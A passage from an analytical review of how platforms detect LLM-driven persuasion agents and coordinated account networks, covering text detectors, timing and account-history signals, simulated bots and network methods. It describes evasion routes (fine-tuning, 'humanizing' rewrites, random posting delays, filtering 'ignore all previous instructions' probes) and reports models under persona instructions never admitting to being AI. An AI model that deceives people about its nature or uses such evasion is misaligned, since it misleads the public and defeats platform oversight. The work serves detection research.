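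When agents are rare, most of the accounts a detector flags can be human even if its AUC is about 0.99. Under the same bell-curve assumption, a detector with mBERT's account-level AUC of 0.989 could catch about 82% of bots while wrongly flagging 1% of humans. If one account in 200 were a bot, about 29% of its flags would be correct.

Fox8 is also an easy test. Trokhymovych and colleagues point out that its bots predate today's models and openly revealed themselves. Their operator hadn't filtered out a phrase that identified them as bots. The human accounts come from collections made years before ChatGPT, while the bots were writing about cryptocurrency in 2023, so a detector could partly be recognising the subject or the period. The new classifiers were less likely to learn this kind of shortcut, because each imitated message in their training data replied to the same thread as a real one.

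In the imitation data, messages were harder to detect when they came from a larger model or from one given more context about the user. The XLM-RoBERTa classifier's AUC was 0.978 on text from a small model (8 billion parameters) and 0.961 on text from a large one (235 billion). It was 0.986 when the writing model was given only the persona and the current thread, and 0.953 when it was also given the user's behaviour in similar threads. These drops are small, but the classifier had trained on output from the same two models. Binoculars had no such training, and its AUC fell from 0.73 on the small model's text to 0.61 on the large model's.

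### Current models and long texts

Detectors have become much better at identifying long documents written by AI. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026), Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues asked general-purpose models whether a person or a machine had written a text. Across about 36,000 documents, Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of those written entirely by AI and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human ones. Pangram 4.1, a commercial trained classifier, also caught 97% and flagged no human ones. In 2024, GPT-4o was only 55% accurate on a smaller sample, where guessing would be 50% accurate.

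In theory, recall can't exceed the false positive rate by more than TV, so these figures imply that the TV for these documents is about 0.97 or higher. Better models did not bring machine writing close to human writing, at least when people use them in their default form. One plausible explanation is that companies train chatbots to write in a distinctive, helpful manner, unlike the way most people write.

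An operator can fine-tune a model, or train it further, to write more like real users. Dawkins and colleagues did this to four models with as few as 800 real tweets, at a cost of between 3 cents and $26 per model. A trained classifier had detected the original models' tweets with up to 99% accuracy, but it did much worse on the fine-tuned ones, and human judges got 54% right. Trokhymovych and colleagues left fine-tuning out of their imitation experiment because they thought it too demanding for operators to use at scale. That may be true of a separate model for every persona, but one model that writes like Twitter users in general is evidently cheap to make.

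Rewriting the text is another way to avoid being detected. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that detectors caught fewer than 4% of AI-written abstracts after a "humanizing" step. The 97% figure therefore applies to writers who aren't trying to evade detection.

Current models can also guess which company's model wrote a text. According to Desai and colleagues, the best ones named the right company for about 98% of texts by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. An investigator could use such a guess to decide which company to ask for records. But the same models attributed at least 89% of texts by two recent Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, to Anthropic's Claude, so an investigator looking into a campaign that used Kimi might well ask Anthropic for records it doesn't have.

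Detecting machines from their text also carries a privacy risk. Given a single recent Reddit comment and no other help, Claude Fable 5.2 named the account behind it 31% of the time. A platform that used such a model to look for machines could also use it to unmask people who write under pseudonyms.

### Short posts

The documents in Desai and colleagues' tests averaged 751 words, roughly fifteen times the length of a full tweet. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, measured how well statistical tests detect machine text as texts get shorter. They used encyclopedia articles, news and product reviews, with machine text from two small open models. The middle columns of the table show recall with a separate threshold for each length, set so that the tests flagged about 5% of human texts.

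| Length in tokens | Recall, log-likelihood | Recall, Binoculars | Human texts flagged by Binoculars with the 200-token threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.7% | 10.5% | 29.4% |
| 50 | 9.7% | 21.6% | 16.7% |
| 100 | 20.8% | 29.3% | 19.1% |
| 200 | 36.3% | 59.1% | 6.8% |

Binoculars detects about one in five machine-written texts of tweet length (50 tokens), and log-likelihood does hardly better than flagging texts at random.

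The last column shows a separate danger. A detector's score is an average over tokens, and an average of ten numbers swings more widely than an average of 200. If the human average stays the same at every length, more short human texts cross a fixed threshold by luck. Janga and Zhan give a formula for the effect:

false positive rate at length n = 1 − Φ(z × √(n/n₀))

Here n₀ is the text length for which the threshold was set, and z is how far the threshold lies above the human average, in standard deviations at that length. A threshold with a 1% false positive rate has a z of 2.33. At a quarter of that length, √(n/n₀) is one half, and the rate rises to 12.2%. Setting a threshold for each length prevents this increase but doesn't restore the lost recall. Janga and Zhan propose that the detector return no verdict when a text is too short.

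Training helps with short posts if the training data resembles them. The XLM-RoBERTa classifier of Trokhymovych and colleagues still had an AUC of 0.92 on imitated messages of under 50 characters, but it had been trained on text from the two models that wrote them. For a short post by an unfamiliar model, the fox8 result of about 0.72 is a better estimate, though it may be too high.

An investigator who collects many short posts also has to combine the results in a way that limits false positives. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of human posts, and a platform acts against any account with at least one flagged post. If the errors were independent, the platform would act against 63% of people with 100 posts. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found a smaller effect of this kind among university applicants from before ChatGPT. False positives were more common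 per applicant than per essay because each applicant submitted several essays. Averaging scores across posts avoids the problem but misses accounts that use a model only occasionally.

### Second-language writers and other languages

Early detectors often flagged people who wrote English as a second language. Someone with a smaller vocabulary tends to choose common words, so a detector that measures predictability can misclassify their writing as machine-generated. The problem now depends heavily on the detector. *Style as a Confound* (2026) covers 13 detectors and 135,389 pairs of documents, and Janga and Zhan report that false positive rates in the study ranged from 0% to 100%. The study also identified editing style as a confounding factor, so a gap between native and non-native writers may partly reflect how the texts were edited. Pangram's developers have worked on the issue, and according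 to *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026), the version released in May 2026 makes fewer such errors.

Detectors may also wrongly flag autistic writers more often than others. In *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), an old OpenAI detector flagged 1.9% of Reddit posts by people who were probably autistic and 1.5% of Reddit posts in general. The gap is small, and some of the flagged posts may have been machine-written.

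Even good detectors are weaker outside English. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports that Pangram 4 flagged 2 of 20,100 older web pages but caught only 71% of machine-written texts in other languages. Free tools can be far worse. According to *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026), one popular detector flagged 87.6% of human-written 50-word passages in Kazakh. A platform that applied one threshold worldwide would make most of its mistakes about people the detector's developers had hardly considered.

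### When ordinary people write with a model

Suppose all these problems were solved and a detector could recognise machine text perfectly. It would still find mostly people who use chatbots.

Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*, ran the open detector EditLens on 995,629 LinkedIn posts of at least 50 words from 2025 and 2026. It put 23.2% of them in its highest class, "AI-generated". It also put 6.6% of posts from before ChatGPT in that class, and those must be errors. If the detector makes the same share of errors on recent human posts and misses no machine text, the corrected figure is (23.2 − 6.6) / (100 − 6.6), or about 18%. If it misses some machine text, the true share is higher. Wu and colleagues also cite an estimate that AI generates more than 40% of long LinkedIn posts. Desai and colleagues collected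 1,559 recent public peer reviews, and Pangram labelled 770 of them as AI-written.

LinkedIn may not be typical, because the people who used AI most there wrote about politics in only 1.6% of their posts, compared with 5.9% for those who used it least. The AI-written share of political arguments could therefore be lower. On Reddit, *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) found no sign that machine-written comments had increased faster in question-and-answer communities than elsewhere. That comparison doesn't show how common such comments were overall, and the paper's detector was reliable for only one model's comments.

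If roughly 18% of ordinary accounts post AI-written text, and one account in 1,000 is a covert persuasion agent that writes everything with a model, a perfect AI-text detector would flag about 180 ordinary users for every agent. Learning that a model writes an account's posts would multiply the odds that the account is an agent by less than six. That helps someone who already has a short list of suspects, but it is poor grounds for suspecting an account in the first place. The evidence will weaken further if more ordinary users post AI-written text. They have a reason to, since Wu and colleagues found that an author's AI-assisted posts tended to get more reactions and comments than the same author's other posts.

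Newer tools try to distinguish posts that a model only polished from posts whose ideas also came from a model. Desai and colleagues tested whether models could identify who had supplied a document's ideas as well as who had written its prose. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly identified the ideas as human in 99% of the documents where a model had written or edited a person's text, and as AI-generated in 89% of those that a model had produced entirely. If this worked on short posts, it could clear many people who only want help with their grammar. But the source of the ideas doesn't establish the writer's intent. If an operator supplies the arguments and leaves the wording to an agent, the posts contain human ideas. Conversely, someone annoyed about parking fees may ask a chatbot to come up with a complaint, and the post will contain AI ideas without any intent to deceive.

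## Whether account behaviour gives an LLM agent away

A detector can also ignore what an account writes and look at when it posts, how quickly it replies, whether it returns to its own threads and how long it has existed. Scripted bots often stood out on these measures because their programmers had kept the scripts simple. An LLM agent shows fewer such patterns, and its operator can change most of them in a settings file. All these signals can only help show whether an account is automated.

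### The gaps between posts

Botometer's features included the standard deviation of the gaps between posts, which is small for a script on a timer. Dividing it by the mean gap gives the coefficient of variation (CoV), which lets an analyst compare busy accounts with quiet ones:

CoV = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / mean gap

Suppose one account leaves gaps of 50, 60, 70 and 60 minutes between its five posts, and another leaves gaps of 5, 5, 20 and 210 minutes. Both average an hour. The standard deviations are about 7 and 87 minutes, and dividing by the mean gives CoVs of 0.12 and 1.45. An account that posted at completely random moments would have a CoV of about 1 in the long run.

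An LLM agent acts only when other software sends it a prompt, and the simplest trigger is a timer. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) set its own agents to run every 20 minutes. But an operator can just as easily add random delays, or copy the gaps between posts from a real person's timeline, in which case the agent's CoV will equal that person's. Regular gaps are therefore decent evidence of automation, but their absence is very weak evidence that a human runs the account.

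### Timing on Moltbook

Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. It provides field data on agents that mostly had no reason to pass as human. Many of them run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that wakes an agent at intervals.

In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) calculated the CoV of 9,838 accounts that had posted at least five times in the forum's first two weeks. Li took a CoV below 0.5 as a sign that the agent was running by itself, and one above 1 as a sign that a person was prompting it by hand. Only 15.3% of the accounts were below 0.5, and 54.8% were above 1.

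*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) studied 100 of the most active accounts over 40 days, counting both posts and comments. It found 99 irregular and interpreted this as a sign of automation. One account had performed 58,995 actions, with a median gap of 0.012 seconds between actions.

The two teams drew opposite conclusions from uneven timing. Both could be right about the accounts they studied, since a program that submits a batch of comments and then stops also produces very uneven gaps. The CoV can't distinguish that program from a person, but the shortest gaps can, because nobody types a comment in a hundredth of a second.

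Some of the accounts Li classed as regular may also have looked that way by chance. Five posts give only four gaps, and an account that posted at random moments would have a CoV below 0.5 between 13% and 20% of the time, depending on the formula used for the standard deviation. This becomes much less likely with more posts, so how much of Li's 15.3% is due to chance depends on how many accounts had only just enough posts to qualify. The other 82% of accounts on the forum had posted too rarely for Li to classify.

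Li's main check used a 44-hour outage, after which every owner had to log their agent in again. Irregular accounts made up 87.7% of those that posted in the first six hours, and Li concluded that agents prompted by people had returned first. Elsewhere, Li explains a high share of regular accounts in the days after the restart by supposing that self-running agents had resumed before people did. These explanations conflict. Since every agent needed its owner to log it in, it is also hard to see how returning early would show that an agent ran on its own.

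Li acknowledges having no accounts known to be self-running or human-prompted. Such accounts would be hard to identify even on a forum for agents. *When Agents Talk* (2026) points out that owners write the files that set an agent's beliefs and posting rules, and that some people bypassed the forum's checks meant to keep humans out.

### Habits that an operator can change

Many early bots posted through the night. LLM agents can too, but Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026), in *Let There Be Claws*, found that 54.8% of the Moltbook posts they collected fell within the same six hours of the day, where an even spread would give 25%. Perhaps owners tended to start their agents while they were awake. A covert operator can set quiet hours to suit the persona's time zone. Daily rhythm may still help detection when people supervise the agent. If staff eight time zones away have to approve every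 post by an account posing as a pensioner in Ohio, the account may post mostly during the staff's working hours.

Scripts also used to react faster than anyone could read. On Moltbook, half of the posts that received a comment got their first within 55 seconds, according to Zerhoudi and colleagues. A typical agent is slower than that figure suggests, since the first comment comes from the fastest of many, but an agent with no reason to wait will usually answer quickly.

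An agent can easily be programmed to reply at human speed. This can hide a single agent, but it limits how much one account can write, which removes much of the advantage of using a machine. The debaters in the persuasion experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply. An agent that kept to that pace for two hours a day would write about 75 replies, so an operator who wanted 7,500 a day would need 100 accounts. The operator would have to pay for those accounts and risk that they resemble one another.

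The mix of actions exposed amplifiers, which did little except repost. To measure this mix, analysts write an account's history as a string of letters (for example, O for an original post, R for a repost and P for a reply) and see how far a compression program can shrink it. A hundred reposts in a row shrink far more than a varied history of the same length. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) recommends a related measure, the entropy of the sequence, on the grounds that people move between liking, browsing and replying less predictably than bots do.

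In 91.4% of Moltbook threads that drew comments, the author never joined in, whereas Reddit users take part in roughly 30–40% of their own threads. Zerhoudi and colleagues trace such patterns to the forum's instruction files. Agents followed the steps on a checklist but mostly ignored general advice until somebody added it as a step. The researchers who ran their agents every 20 minutes had included a step telling them to reply to comments on their own posts. A persuasion agent would need that step anyway, because it has to keep replying to win an argument.

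An operator can also make an agent's choice of topics look normal. Spam bots rarely posted about anything but the product they were selling, while 97.9% of Moltbook's agents never posted in a community that matched their own profile. An operator can correct either fault by giving the agent a few ordinary interests and having it write about them. The agent still has to sometimes raise the subject it was built to promote, as people who care about a cause also do.

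### Age and history

An operator can't edit the creation date a platform records for an account, or quickly create years of activity. Katyal (2026), in *Account-history features for social bot detection*, tested whether such information could replace text as a way to detect bots as language models improve. The dataset had 2,432 Twitter accounts from 2017–18, 1,045 of them labelled as bots. A random forest using 24 features, such as account age, follower ratios, profile completeness and username structure, had a cross-validated AUC of 0.977. Another, using only the biography and a single tweet, had an AUC of 0.830.

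Katyal then altered the bots' tweets to have human-like numbers of links, hashtags and mentions, and removed long runs of capitals. On the test accounts, the text classifier's AUC fell from 0.842 to 0.785. The history classifier's AUC was bound to stay at 0.981, because that classifier uses no features that depend on what a tweet says. The experiment therefore shows that text features are fragile, but it doesn't test whether account history exposes an LLM agent. The experiment used no language model, and Katyal notes that none of the bots were confirmed to be LLM-driven.

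Annotators had also decided which accounts were bots by looking at their profiles, so a classifier that uses profiles may partly be learning the annotators' rules. The human accounts were unusual in that 46% were verified, compared with 1% of the bots. X has sold verification since late 2022, so an operator can now buy that signal.

To test the classifier on outside data, Katyal scored 100 accounts from twibot-2020, but did not have their labels. The highest-scoring accounts had few followers and handles such as Richard37226643, and Katyal considered these traits plausible for bots. But Twitter itself gave many new users handles of that form. Even if the classifier kept its false positive rate of 3.4% and recall of 88% on other data, only about 12% of the accounts it flagged would be bots in a population where one account in 200 was a bot.

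A test of account age does not catch purchased accounts, as Katyal acknowledges, but their posting history may show an abrupt change. An account that posted occasionally about model trains for six years and then argued intensely about politics for six weeks would be worth a closer look. Katyal did not test this. People do change their interests, particularly before elections, so the false positive rate would need to be measured on ordinary users during a campaign.

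### Tests on LLM-driven accounts

Researchers have very few confirmed LLM bots to study. Before the fox8 botnet, Yang and Menczer could cite only 23 self-declared Twitter bots that posted machine-generated text, and some of those used methods older than language models. Qiao, Li and colleagues therefore made their own bots for *BotSim* (2025). They collected a year of activity by 1,907 real Reddit users in six news communities, then added 1,000 agents driven by GPT-4o-mini to a simulated copy of those communities. The agents had to spread disinformation about the war in Ukraine, the Israeli-Palestinian conflict and American politics, and to hide this by discussing other international news. The researchers also gave the model statistics on how often real users posted and commented, so that the agents' activity would look normal.

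Eleven existing detectors were then trained on part of this dataset, BotSim-24, and tested on the rest. A random forest that used profile and activity numbers was 75.7% accurate, compared with 85.0% on twibot-2020 and 97.0% on cresci-2015. Labelling every BotSim-24 account "human" would have been 65.6% accurate. The detectors had been trained on other agents from the same simulator, so an operator's unfamiliar agents could well be harder to detect. However, the older datasets make earlier detection look better than it was, since some were easy to classify for reasons that had little to do with bots.

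Graph neural networks did better, and the best reached 89.9%. Qiao, Li and colleagues found that this was probably because the real users had written everything before the agents existed, so no human in the dataset ever replied to a bot. A network given data on who replies to whom can use this gap to recognise the bots. When the researchers randomly reversed some of the links to imitate human replies, accuracy fell, then recovered as further reversals created a new pattern. The gap would not exist on a real forum, where people would reply to a persuasive agent.

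Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE-Bot*, report much higher accuracy: 98.46% on fox8 and 97.50% on BotSim-24. Their detector combines profile information, AI-text scores for an account's posts and the compressed string of actions. They also tested each kind of data alone:

| Data available to the detector | Accuracy on fox8 | Accuracy on BotSim-24 |
|---|---|---|
| All three kinds | 98.5% | 97.5% |
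| Profile only | 98.5% | 99.0% |
| AI-text scores only | 82.2% | 79.5% |
| String of actions only | 88.2% | 55.0% |

Most of the fox8 bots could be identified from their string of actions, but their operator was careless in other ways too. On BotSim-24, where the researchers had modelled the agents' activity on that of real users, the same method did only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Nearly all of the detection accuracy on both datasets came from the profile.

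This is a reason for suspicion, because the bots' and humans' profiles came from different sources and, in fox8, from different years. One bot that Wang and colleagues present as a typical success had "Web3" and "SBF" in its biography, terms from the cryptocurrency boom that few people would have used when researchers collected the human accounts. In BotSim-24, a language model invented the bots' usernames and descriptions. In the original BotSim tests, detectors that used only profile and activity numbers scored below 78%, so the written parts of the profile may have raised TRACE-Bot's score to 99%.

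Wang and colleagues split each dataset at random into training and test accounts. They never trained on one dataset and tested on the other, so neither headline figure measures performance on an unfamiliar dataset. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* recommends harder tests, such as training on an old election and testing on current debate, or training on X and testing on Mastodon. It also recommends comparing bots with very active but innocent users, whom a platform would be most likely to flag by mistake.

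### Learning the simulator

The main objection to training on agents built by researchers is that a detector may learn traits produced by the simulation. Ng and Carley (2025), in *Are LLM-Powered Social Media Bots Realistic?*, show how much simulated agents can differ from real accounts. They used GPT-4.1-mini to run 45,745 agents that argued about a fictional song contest, and compared the agents' 77,037 tweets with figures from about 200 million X users. The values below are averages per post.

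| Measure | Simulated agents | Bots on X | Humans on X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashtags | 1.93 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| First-person pronouns | 1.38 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Words with negative sentiment | 0.01 | 1.56 | 1.59 |
| Abusive words | 0.001 | 0.13 | 0.09 |

A detector trained on these agents would learn that bots are polite and use four times as many hashtags as people. Ng and Carley attribute the hashtags to their prompt and the lack of abuse to the model's safeguards. The simulated network was also unrealistic. Three measures of how connected the agents were all had the same tiny average, far below the figures for real bots and humans. Ng and Carley attribute this to the simulator's strict rule for deciding who interacted with whom.

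Better instructions narrowed some of the gaps. When the prompt included an example of a negative tweet, negative words rose from 0.01 to 0.58 per post, still well short of the human figure. Asking for a set rate of abusive words produced 0.14, slightly more than real bots use. So the differences reflect one prompt and one simulator more than LLM agents in general. *Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks* (2025) argues that researchers should measure how realistic simulated users are before drawing conclusions from them, and it makes sense to do the same before training a detector.

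There is still a good case for synthetic data. Researchers know which accounts they created, whereas people who label newer bots by eye miss most of them. Simulation also avoids the serious ethical problems of releasing disguised agents among real users to obtain labels. Researchers can repeat a simulation whenever a new model appears, changing one of the agents' habits at a time to see which signals still work. Synthetic training data can also transfer. The text classifiers that Trokhymovych and colleagues trained on imitated messages worked well on fox8, which was not in their training data, but nobody has shown the same for single-account behaviour.

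Simulation results are more trustworthy when the detector fails. If researchers can hide an agent's habits with a table of Reddit statistics, an operator can too. A high detection score is harder to interpret, because an operator's agents may not share the flaw that the detector found in the simulated ones.

### Questioning a suspected account

All these methods depend on the account acting first, but an investigator can also message the account and examine its reply. *RealityTest* (2026), which examines how people probe for AI, distinguishes direct questions such as "Are you AI or human?" from questions about the other party's life and background.

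Asking an LLM agent whether it is an AI achieves little if it has been instructed to lie. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of romance scams, tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 with instructions to maintain a human persona. Each model received five different challenges, 20 times each, including an appeal to admit the truth because deception is unethical. None of the 300 answers revealed that it came from an AI.

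Questions about the present can work better. In *IMPersona* (2025), participants consistently identified AI partners by asking about very recent events, such as the latest Super Bowl halftime show, or about local conditions where the partner was supposed to be. These questions work because a model's training data end at some date. A careful operator can remove much of this weakness by giving the agent web search. Local knowledge that nobody has put online is harder to fake, but the investigator has to know the answer too.

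*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) shows how badly questioning can fail. Judges chatted with a person and a model, then decided which was human. They chose GPT-4.5 in 75.5% of games with online participants and 69.2% of games with undergraduates when it was told to adopt a persona. Without a persona, they chose it in 42.1% of games with online participants. Each time judges chose the model, they also mistook a real person for a machine, so an investigator with the same skills would accuse many innocent people. Questions about the weather and human experiences were among the least useful, perhaps because judges could not check a stranger's answers.

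Some judges tried commands such as "ignore all previous instructions", which are meant to make a model drop its role. These can be informative when they work. Suppose one account in 1,000 is an agent, one agent in ten obeys such a command, and one person in 1,000 plays along as a joke. An account that obeys then has about a 9% chance of being an agent, up from 0.1%. An account that doesn't obey still has about a 0.09% chance, so not obeying is only weak evidence that an account isn't an agent.

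A careful agent has other ways to avoid detection. Its software can filter out suspicious commands before the model reads them, or alert a person to take over the conversation. The agent can also ignore requests to prove it is human, as people on social media often do when a stranger asks. Even an agent that admits to being a machine may not disclose whom it works for.

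## Detecting groups of coordinated accounts

Accounts that serve one campaign tend to do the same things, so an operator can make each account look ordinary and still leave evidence of coordination across the group. The Rome candidate's retweeters looked ordinary individually but retweeted the same tweets within minutes, and the fox8 bots densely followed one another. The survey *Beyond Disinformation* (2026) points out that studying such accounts one at a time can miss what connects them.

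Researchers therefore began to compare accounts with each other to look for coordination, whether by software, paid staff or volunteers who use their own names.

### From shared links to clusters

*Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2020) sets out a general method that includes many earlier detectors as special cases. The method assumes that people who act independently seldom behave very alike. An investigator guesses what an operator's accounts might have in common, then chooses a trace that fits the guess. If the operator wants to promote a website, the trace might be links. Other possible traces are images, hashtags, retweets, posting times and usernames.

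The investigator then records which account used which item, leaving out accounts with too little activity to compare, and calculates a similarity for every pair. A common measure is the Jaccard coefficient, which divides the number of items that both accounts used by the number that at least one of them used. Suppose two accounts share ten links each, and eight of the links are the same. Together they have shared 12 different links (10 + 10 − 8), so

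Jaccard coefficient = 8/12 ≈ 0.67

These similarities are the ties between accounts in a similarity network. The investigator deletes the weak ties, often keeping only the strongest 1% or 0.5%, and looks at the clusters that remain connected. Pacheco and colleagues recommend checking the clusters by hand, because the calculation can't show whether a group is malicious or automated.

An overlap of 0.67 is weak evidence of coordination if the eight links in common lead to the day's biggest news stories, so many researchers give rare items more weight. Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026), in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, use the weight ln(1 + N/n), where N is the number of accounts and n is the number that used the item. Among 10,000 accounts, a link that 5,000 of them shared has a weight of 1.1, and a link that only five shared has a weight of 7.6. They compare accounts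 by cosine similarity, which is 0 for accounts with nothing in common and 1 for accounts that use the same items in the same proportions. If the eight links in common each have a weight of 1.1 and each account's other two links have a weight of 7.6, the cosine similarity is 0.08. With the weights swapped, it is 0.99, although the Jaccard coefficient is 0.67 in both cases.

### Protest images and a gun-control app

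Pacheco and colleagues tried the method on five Twitter datasets. One consisted of 31,772 tweets with images about the 2019 Hong Kong protests. The researchers compared the images by colour, because Twitter gave every upload a new address and comparing addresses would not have revealed copies. Comparing colours also let them match copies that had been cropped or brightened slightly. They dropped accounts with fewer than five of these tweets, calculated Jaccard coefficients and kept the top 1% of ties. This left 315 accounts in three clusters. One cluster posted images in favour of the protests, and the other two posted images against them.

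Another dataset covered the weeks around the 2018 midterm elections in the United States. The researchers linked accounts that had used the same sequence of at least five hashtags on the same day. On 22 October 2018 they found 32 groups, ranging from a pair of accounts promoting an online casino to 404 accounts that all tweeted through an app called Backfire Trump. Whenever somebody died from gun violence, the app posted messages to President Trump on its users' behalf, calling for stricter gun laws.

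The method correctly identified these 404 accounts as coordinated, and software wrote their tweets. But their owners may have installed an app to support a cause they believed in, in which case nobody was hiding a goal.

Pacheco and colleagues also looked up Botometer scores for three of the datasets. In two of them, most of the coordinated accounts had human-like scores. Because Botometer makes errors, this is weak evidence that people ran the accounts, but an investigator who relied on bot scores would have missed most of them.

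### Tests against accounts that Twitter removed

Case studies don't show how many coordinated accounts a method misses. To measure this, researchers have used Twitter's published archives of accounts it removed and attributed to state-backed operations. The labels record Twitter's judgement that the accounts were deceptive and belonged to the same operation, regardless of whether people or software ran them.

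Luceri, Pantè and colleagues (2023), in *Unmasking the Web of Deceit*, used 49 million tweets from operations in six countries. For comparison, they took ordinary users who had used the same hashtags in the same periods. They first tested the usual approach of deleting weak ties and flagging every account that still had a tie. The table shows average AUCs with earlier researchers' thresholds and with the thresholds that worked best on the labelled accounts.

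| Trace | AUC, earlier thresholds | AUC, best thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Retweeting the same people very quickly | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Retweeting the same tweets | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| Sharing the same links | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| Using the same sequence of hashtags | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Posting similar text | 0.47 | 0.52 |

Researchers without labels had set the earlier thresholds very strictly to avoid accusing ordinary users, and those thresholds did little better than guessing. For retweets and links, they kept only the top 0.5% of ties, but keeping the top 20% worked best.

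Luceri and colleagues got better results by combining the traces. They linked two accounts if they were linked in any of the five networks, then scored each account by its eigenvector centrality, which is high for accounts with many ties to other well-connected accounts. This raised the AUC to 0.84. A classifier trained on labelled accounts' positions in the combined network reached 0.95.

Some of this success may come from how researchers collected the data. Twitter released every tweet by the removed accounts, but the comparison set has at most 100 tweets per user. The Chinese data has about 2,700 tweets per removed account and 46 per ordinary one. An account with about 60 times as many tweets has many more chances to have something in common with another account.

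Combining several kinds of trace helps because campaigns leave different ones, and an investigator facing a new campaign doesn't know which to choose. *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues, 2025) compared 20 methods on 26 operations. Methods based on shared retweets failed on Iranian campaigns, and methods based on retweets or links had trouble with campaigns that worked mainly through hashtags.

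Results vary widely between operations even when several traces are combined. Silva and colleagues combined retweets, hashtags and links, and tested their method on nine operations. The average AUC was about 0.75, but individual values ranged from 0.34 for one of the Iranian operations to 0.97 for a Cuban one and 1.00 for a Venezuelan one. An AUC of 0.34 means that a random ordinary account looked more coordinated than a random member of the operation about two times in three.

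These figures also leave out quiet accounts. Silva and colleagues scored only accounts with at least ten usable posts of some kind, which excluded about half of the removed accounts. Roughly half of the scored accounts belonged to an operation. On a real platform, both that share and the precision would be far lower.

### How much similarity is too much

Keeping the top 1% of ties is flawed because every dataset has a top 1%, even if nobody in it is coordinating. Time limits are just as arbitrary. Panayiotou et al. (2026), in *Setting the clock*, found that researchers' limits for counting two actions as simultaneous ranged from a few seconds to several weeks.

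A better approach is to estimate how similar two accounts would be by chance. Silva and colleagues list every use of every item and, in effect, shuffle the items among the accounts 100,000 times. Each shuffle preserves each account's level of activity and each item's popularity but randomizes who shared what. A pair's p-value is the share of shuffles in which the two accounts are at least as similar as they were in the real data. A small p-value means the similarity would be surprising if the accounts were independent.

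In the Cuban data, two pairs of accounts each had a hashtag similarity of about 0.74. The less active pair had a p-value below 0.01. The more active pair had a p-value above 0.9, so its similarity was lower than chance would usually produce. Two accounts that each use hashtags 500 times will typically reach a similarity above 0.9 by chance, compared with about 0.2 for accounts that use them ten times. A fixed similarity threshold would therefore flag accounts simply because they are active.

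Small p-values still have to be interpreted carefully, because testing many pairs of accounts produces many small p-values by chance. Ten thousand accounts form about 50 million pairs, and if all the accounts were independent, about 500,000 pairs would have a p-value below 0.01. An investigator has to find a group whose members are all tied to each other more strongly than chance would explain.

Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026), in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, worked out when this is possible. They give each pair the score −ln(p) − 1, which averages zero for independent accounts. Let μ be the average score within a coordinated group of k accounts, hidden among n accounts in total. Two standard tests, one that adds up all the scores and one that looks for the strongest pattern in the whole table of scores, can detect the group once

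μ > min( √n / (k − 1), √(2n(n − 1)) / (k(k − 1)) )

The next table applies this to 10,000 accounts. The last column converts μ into a typical p-value (a geometric mean), which would be 0.37 for independent accounts.

| Accounts in the group | Average score needed | Typical p-value of a pair |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11.1 | 0.000006 |
| 50 | 2.0 | 0.05 |
| 200 | 0.36 | 0.26 |

A group of 200 can be detectable even if each pair looks only slightly unusual, but a group of ten has to be extremely synchronised to be detected. Slower methods could do better in principle, but in this model no method is reliable below a certain μ, which is about 0.47 for a group of 50. The formula assumes that every pair has something to compare and that the scores are independent, which isn't quite true of real accounts. It still suggests that an operator with a few persuasive agents is much harder to find than one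 who needs hundreds of amplifiers.

The three researchers then tested their approach on the same 26 operations. Its best median F1 was 0.62, for reposts of the same post. The best of the 20 earlier methods had reached 0.39. This is progress, but the researchers gave their algorithm the number of accounts to find, which an investigator would not know.

They also found that a tight cluster is weak evidence of an operation. Their algorithms found groups denser than chance in nearly every network, including those where the algorithms detected none of the operation's accounts. When they pooled all the traces, the group their main algorithm picked out was usually mostly ordinary users, with a median precision between 4% and 22% depending on how they defined chance.

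The crudest definitions of chance, which ignore people's daily rhythms, were best at recovering the operations. The researchers take this as a sign that the labelled accounts weren't hiding in ordinary patterns of activity. Twitter may have caught the operators who didn't bother to hide, so results on its archives could overstate how well these methods detect those who do.

### Fans, activists and other innocent groups

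Real people also act together. Supporters of a football club repost the same goals, and activists agree on a hashtag and when to use it. Readers who press the share button on a news site post identical text. Silva and colleagues' shuffling corrects for busy accounts and popular items but not for shared interests, so two keen fans of an obscure band could still have a very small p-value. *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis* (2020) reports that legitimate communities and unfamiliar campaigns made its classifier less accurate.

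Whether accounts appear coordinated can depend on whether they are compared with ordinary users. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of Inter-state Coordination amongst State-backed Information Operations*, studied the accounts in Twitter's archives and concluded that thirteen states had deliberately coordinated their operations with one another. Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interaction Patterns*, added ordinary users who had discussed the same topics at the same time. Accounts run from Egypt and the United Arab Emirates had seemed to interact suspiciously often with Qatari ones, but the pattern was not statistically significant once ordinary users were taken into account (p = 0.49 for retweets and 0.44 for replies). None of the 197 tests found significant coordination between states. This removes the evidence that the states cooperated, but it doesn't prove that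 they never did, particularly as the comparison users came from a rough search by hashtag.

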